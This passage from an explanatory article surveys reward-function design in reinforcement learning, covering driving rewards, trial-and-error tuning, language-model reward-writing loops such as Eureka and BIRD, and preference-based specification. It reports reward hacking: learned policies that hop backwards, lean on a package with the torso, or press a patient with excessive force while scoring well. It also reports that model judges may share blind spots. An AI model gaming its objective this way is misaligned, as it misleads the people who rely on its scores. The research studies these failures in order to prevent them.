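| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 functions clearly included shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | A plainly worse trip scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | The function accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 failed |
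| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents repeatedly do something unwanted that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | The function ignores something that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to suit the learner | All 8 whose authors described their process |
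| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the task | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight. Each habit is wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. In the mild loophole, a racing agent missed the fastest line because its reward favoured keeping to the middle of the track. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight of the 13 papers with clear shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping.

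The second check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the car that stays parked, but seven of the nine functions for which the scores could be calculated scored the crash higher.

Suppose a car on a 10 km trip earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 4 points for a crash. A car that crashes after 5 km earns 5 − 4 = 1, while a parked car earns 0, so the function ranks the crash above staying parked. Raising the penalty to 10 corrects the order, because the crash then earns 5 − 10 = −5.

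The third check asks how often such a function would let the car crash before it preferred to leave the car parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the two options are equally good when

score for staying parked = p × score for a successful trip + (1 − p) × score for a crash

With a penalty of 10, the equation is 0 = 10p − 5(1 − p), so p is one third. The function gives a parked car the same expected score as a car that crashes on two trips out of three. Those three trips cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km, or 10 km per crash. In this simple case, the break-even distance per crash in kilometres always equals the penalty in points, so a designer who wants at least 100,000 km between crashes needs a penalty of 100,000.

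All nine published functions would rate as acceptable a car that crashed more often than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. For the strictest function, the car could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for such a driver. Their estimate is rough, because they multiplied the crash rate for that age group by 37 to allow for the alcohol, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine functions came from a racing game.

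An agent trained on one of these functions may still drive well. In the example with a penalty of 4, a crash halfway earns 1 point and a completed trip earns 10, so a skilled agent scores higher by avoiding crashes. The fault matters when the agent can't drive safely, because of ice on the road or too little training, and the function still rewards setting off.

A very large penalty might teach an untrained agent never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They also suspect that the papers contain no catastrophic loopholes because the designers had already found them by trial and error and tuned them away.

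### Thirty experts and four numbers

Trial and error is also the usual way to design reward functions outside driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent had used it for their most recent reward function. The researchers then tested how the method affects the result.

Their task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps, in which it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry at any step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only if it isn't thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

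Booth and colleagues first compared 5,196 choices of the four numbers under different learning settings. Some choices worked well with one discount factor, learning rate or algorithm and badly with another. Rankings of the reward functions by agent performance were largely uncorrelated across settings. A function tuned with one learner may therefore be a poor choice for the next. Comparing algorithms on a tuned function is also unfair, because the function favours the algorithm it was tuned with.

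They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and the four numbers, and to train the best agent they could. Of these, 68 per cent overfitted the reward to their algorithm or settings, meaning that another function would have done better across a wider range of learners. More seriously, 53 per cent wrote a function whose best policy was not the best policy for the task. All of them could have written a correct function by giving 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Learners can often manage with that reward, but they learn more slowly.

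The researchers trace many of the invalid functions to a misunderstanding of what a reward means. Experts tended to rate how good each situation was, while the learner adds the ratings up over time. Suppose a designer gives 0 for being thirsty, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The order is sensible, but an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns close to 0.8 per step. If the food is six steps away, an agent that walks back and forth between the two averages only about 0.6, because it earns nothing when it is thirsty on the way back to the water. The best policy under these rewards is therefore to stay at the water and never eat.

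A flawed objective function can still produce a good agent if learning stops before the agent finds the function's best policy. Trial and error can't reveal the fault then, but a stronger learner or a longer run may expose it later.

If experts write rewards as rough hints, agents could treat them as hints. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind. The agent then plans cautiously in unfamiliar situations. Booth and colleagues see their own findings as support for this approach.

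### A score for the reward function itself

Another response is to warn designers before they train anything. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a score that does this. A person watches pairs of recorded attempts at a task and says which of each pair is better. A program then works out which attempt earns the higher return under the proposed reward function. If P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree, the score is

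(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

where X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties and Y the pairs that only the person ties. A function that agrees on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on 3 scores 9/15 = 0.6. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. The crash test for driving rewards is a comparison of the same sort with a single pair of trips.

In the trial, eleven practitioners each had to set the eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. All saw 15 pairs of video clips with one expert's preferences, and the returns that their current weights gave to each clip. Six also saw the score, which updated after every change.

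Agents trained on the final rewards of those six landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five (p = 0.042). The group with the score also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. The groups are very small, and the spread of results in the group without the score is what one would see if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One or two more or less skilled participants could therefore have changed the results. Participants with the score still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

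Both groups in the trial had nearly the same information. The five without the score could have counted the matching pairs themselves, so the benefit came from having a single number to work towards. But that number is another proxy. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the score, warns that it can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. The score also covers only the behaviour in the clips, and a search may find behaviour that nobody recorded. A reward function could agree with all 15 preferences and still give its highest return to behaviour like the CoastRunners boat's circling.

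Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward models directly to increase a smoothed version of the score. These models did as well as or better than conventionally trained ones on Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, and they captured different driving styles more distinctly in the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

### How a language model writes a reward

Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, hands the trial and error to a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the loop and reruns it:

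1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. It doesn't see any reward that came with the simulator.
2. A reinforcement learner trains a separate policy under each function.
3. A program measures how often each policy succeeds at the task.
4. The system keeps the reward function whose policy did best.
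5. It summarises how each term of that function changed during training, and the language model uses the summary to write the next batch.

In one run, the language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, while the worst produced one that never succeeded. The next batch began as revisions of the best function.

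This puts one search inside another. The inner learner optimises the reward that the language model wrote, and the outer loop optimises the success measure in step 3, which is therefore the proxy objective for the whole process. Someone still has to make sure that a high value means good behaviour, as the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve did with their evaluators.

Model-written rewards have done well on tasks with a clear measure of success. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Policies trained on its rewards succeeded 87 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the benchmark's detailed human-written rewards and 17 per cent for a reward given only on success.

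The contribution of the loop itself is less certain. Wang and colleagues found two common faults in rewards that a language model wrote in one attempt: small rewards that piled up over an episode, and misreadings of the simulator's interface. They ran short training tests and sent warnings back to the model. If the reward was high and the success rate was low, for example, they warned that agents might be collecting shaping rewards without finishing. In a game where the agent has to find a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3 per cent without shaping to 97.6 per cent with this feedback. In a harder game, it rose from 31.2 per cent with one-attempt rewards to 86.7 per cent. But only the loop's prompt had included advice about common faults. When both prompts contained the same advice, tests of three language models on two tasks found no statistically significant difference in any of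 the six comparisons after correction for multiple tests. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from the advice.

### BIRD and the backwards hop

Many variations on Eureka have appeared, each tested in its own way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs them under the same conditions. The researchers compared six methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, and CARD trained four. REvolve, which keeps several groups of reward functions instead of one winner, did best overall. The differences between the others were small and inconsistent.

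The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model its last four turns of work
- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward
- giving the model feedback in summary form
- ranking candidates by success at the task

Neither adding advice about reward writing to the prompt nor keeping 16 survivors instead of one made a clear difference. With 30 tests, chance alone could produce about one apparent benefit, so perhaps not all four benefits are real. The researchers added five simple choices to an existing method and produced two new methods that ranked first and second overall, even on tasks they had not used during development.

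High scores did not always mean natural behaviour. Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each one, and rated whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally. On two tasks for a simulated humanoid, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the maximum under the benchmark's own reward, which the paper calls the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural.

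The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose. They often disagreed about what counts as natural, and their ratings correlated at only 0.54 for naturalness, compared with 0.83 for completion. The humanoid result doesn't depend much on their taste, though, because two simple policies that the researchers wrote by hand earned about as much reference reward as the learned ones. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. People had written that reward, so the language models were exploiting a human designer's mistake.

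The researchers found a more dangerous case in a task where a robot arm scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, about the weight of 300 kg. Force is hard to see in a video, and on these care tasks the raters' judgments of completion correlated only weakly with the benchmark score (0.36, compared with 0.78 for simple arm tasks).

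A model that judges videos may have the same trouble. The researchers compared a language model's ratings with the benchmark scores and found that its average error nearly doubled for high-scoring policies, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human raters' error stayed near 0.23 at every level. The language model was therefore least reliable on good policies, where telling policies apart matters most for a search.

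### Selecting for the right behaviour

Lee and colleagues tried to make the loop account for how a robot does a task. Their system, Reward Design Agent, splits the instruction into steps and trains policies as Eureka does. A model then scores every step from videos of each policy, and the system keeps the reward function with the best average score. It also records what went wrong to guide corrections in the next batch.

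In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package. An early reward from Reward Design Agent led it to lean on the package with its torso, which moved the package to the target every time but did not follow the instruction. The system detected that the hands were barely touching the package and rewrote the reward so that moving the package earned points only while both hands were in contact, using the lower of the two hands' contact values. A rating of how well the robot followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's policy.

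Across four humanoid tasks, Reward Design Agent had an average rating of 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, though Eureka succeeded slightly more often. No people gave these ratings. GPT-5 judged the videos during the search, and GPT-4.1, also an OpenAI model, gave the final ratings. If the two models share a blind spot, both would rate a policy that exploits it highly. An independent human panel would have been a better test, particularly since the claw whose failure was hidden by the camera angle fooled a person too.

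Across the trials, automation improved scores more reliably than it improved fit to intent, as expected from a loop that keeps whichever reward function produces the best score. It improved how robots carried out a task when the selection included a judgment of how they did it, but only in ways the judge could observe. The BIRD researchers expect the gap between score and natural behaviour to widen as these methods get stronger, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

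### Starting from outcomes and comparisons

Two proposals from 2026 start with what people want, before anyone writes a formula. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a procedure they hope non-experts could follow. The designer lists goals for the task and keeps asking why each one matters. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, which the designer can measure as trip length in seconds. An algorithm then uses a map of the causal links between measures to pick the least burdensome set that accounts for the others. Answers to questions about preferences determine the weights.

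Suppose only time and money matter, and the designer wants to know what a minute is worth to someone, between 0 and 1 dollar. If a minute is worth 50 cents, a 20-minute trip for 15 dollars and a 30-minute trip for 10 dollars are equally good. Someone who prefers the faster trip must value a minute at more than 50 cents, so the next question tests 75 cents. Each answer halves the range, and ten answers narrow it to about a tenth of a cent. With more than two terms, each answer rules out part of the region of possible weights, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

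Each question splits the weights that remain possible, so some weights always fit every answer. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that a mistaken answer never produces a contradiction. Someone who misreads the first question above will finish with a precise value on the wrong side of 50 cents, and the later answers will not reveal the mistake.

Choosing the measures is harder than fitting the weights. For the goal of avoiding collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child also has a high peak. They recommend using several measures, so that an agent can exploit them all only by doing something close to the intended task. This is plausible but untested, as the paper contains no experiments. The final reward is also a weighted sum, so it can't favour compromises like the delivery robot's third policy.

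The other proposal, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), has some results. It learns a reward without running the agent, because trying out bad policies can be expensive or dangerous. One language model plays the people affected, another leads the discussion, and together they agree on a few measurable quantities, such as the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of a lockdown, with a likely range for each. A program then generates outcomes by picking random values from those ranges. It collects judgments of which of two outcomes is better, choosing pairs that differ in at most two quantities and on which the reward functions still under consideration disagree most. Finally, it fits weights to the judgments.

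They tested this on pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving, and measured success with the trajectory alignment coefficient. Language models often did badly when asked to write the reward directly, and even giving them a very detailed description of the true reward frequently did not help. Rewards learned from comparisons agreed with the true reward much more closely, and matched or beat rewards learned from real runs of the simulator.

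In these tests the "true reward" was a formula, and the answers to the questions came from either that formula or a language model. Real people may hesitate, contradict themselves or find an invented outcome hard to imagine. The researchers also measured agreement on 500 trajectories from agents that had trained on the true reward. That training did not push the agents to exploit flaws in the learned reward, so the measure is weak evidence of what flaws an agent would find if it trained on the learned reward.
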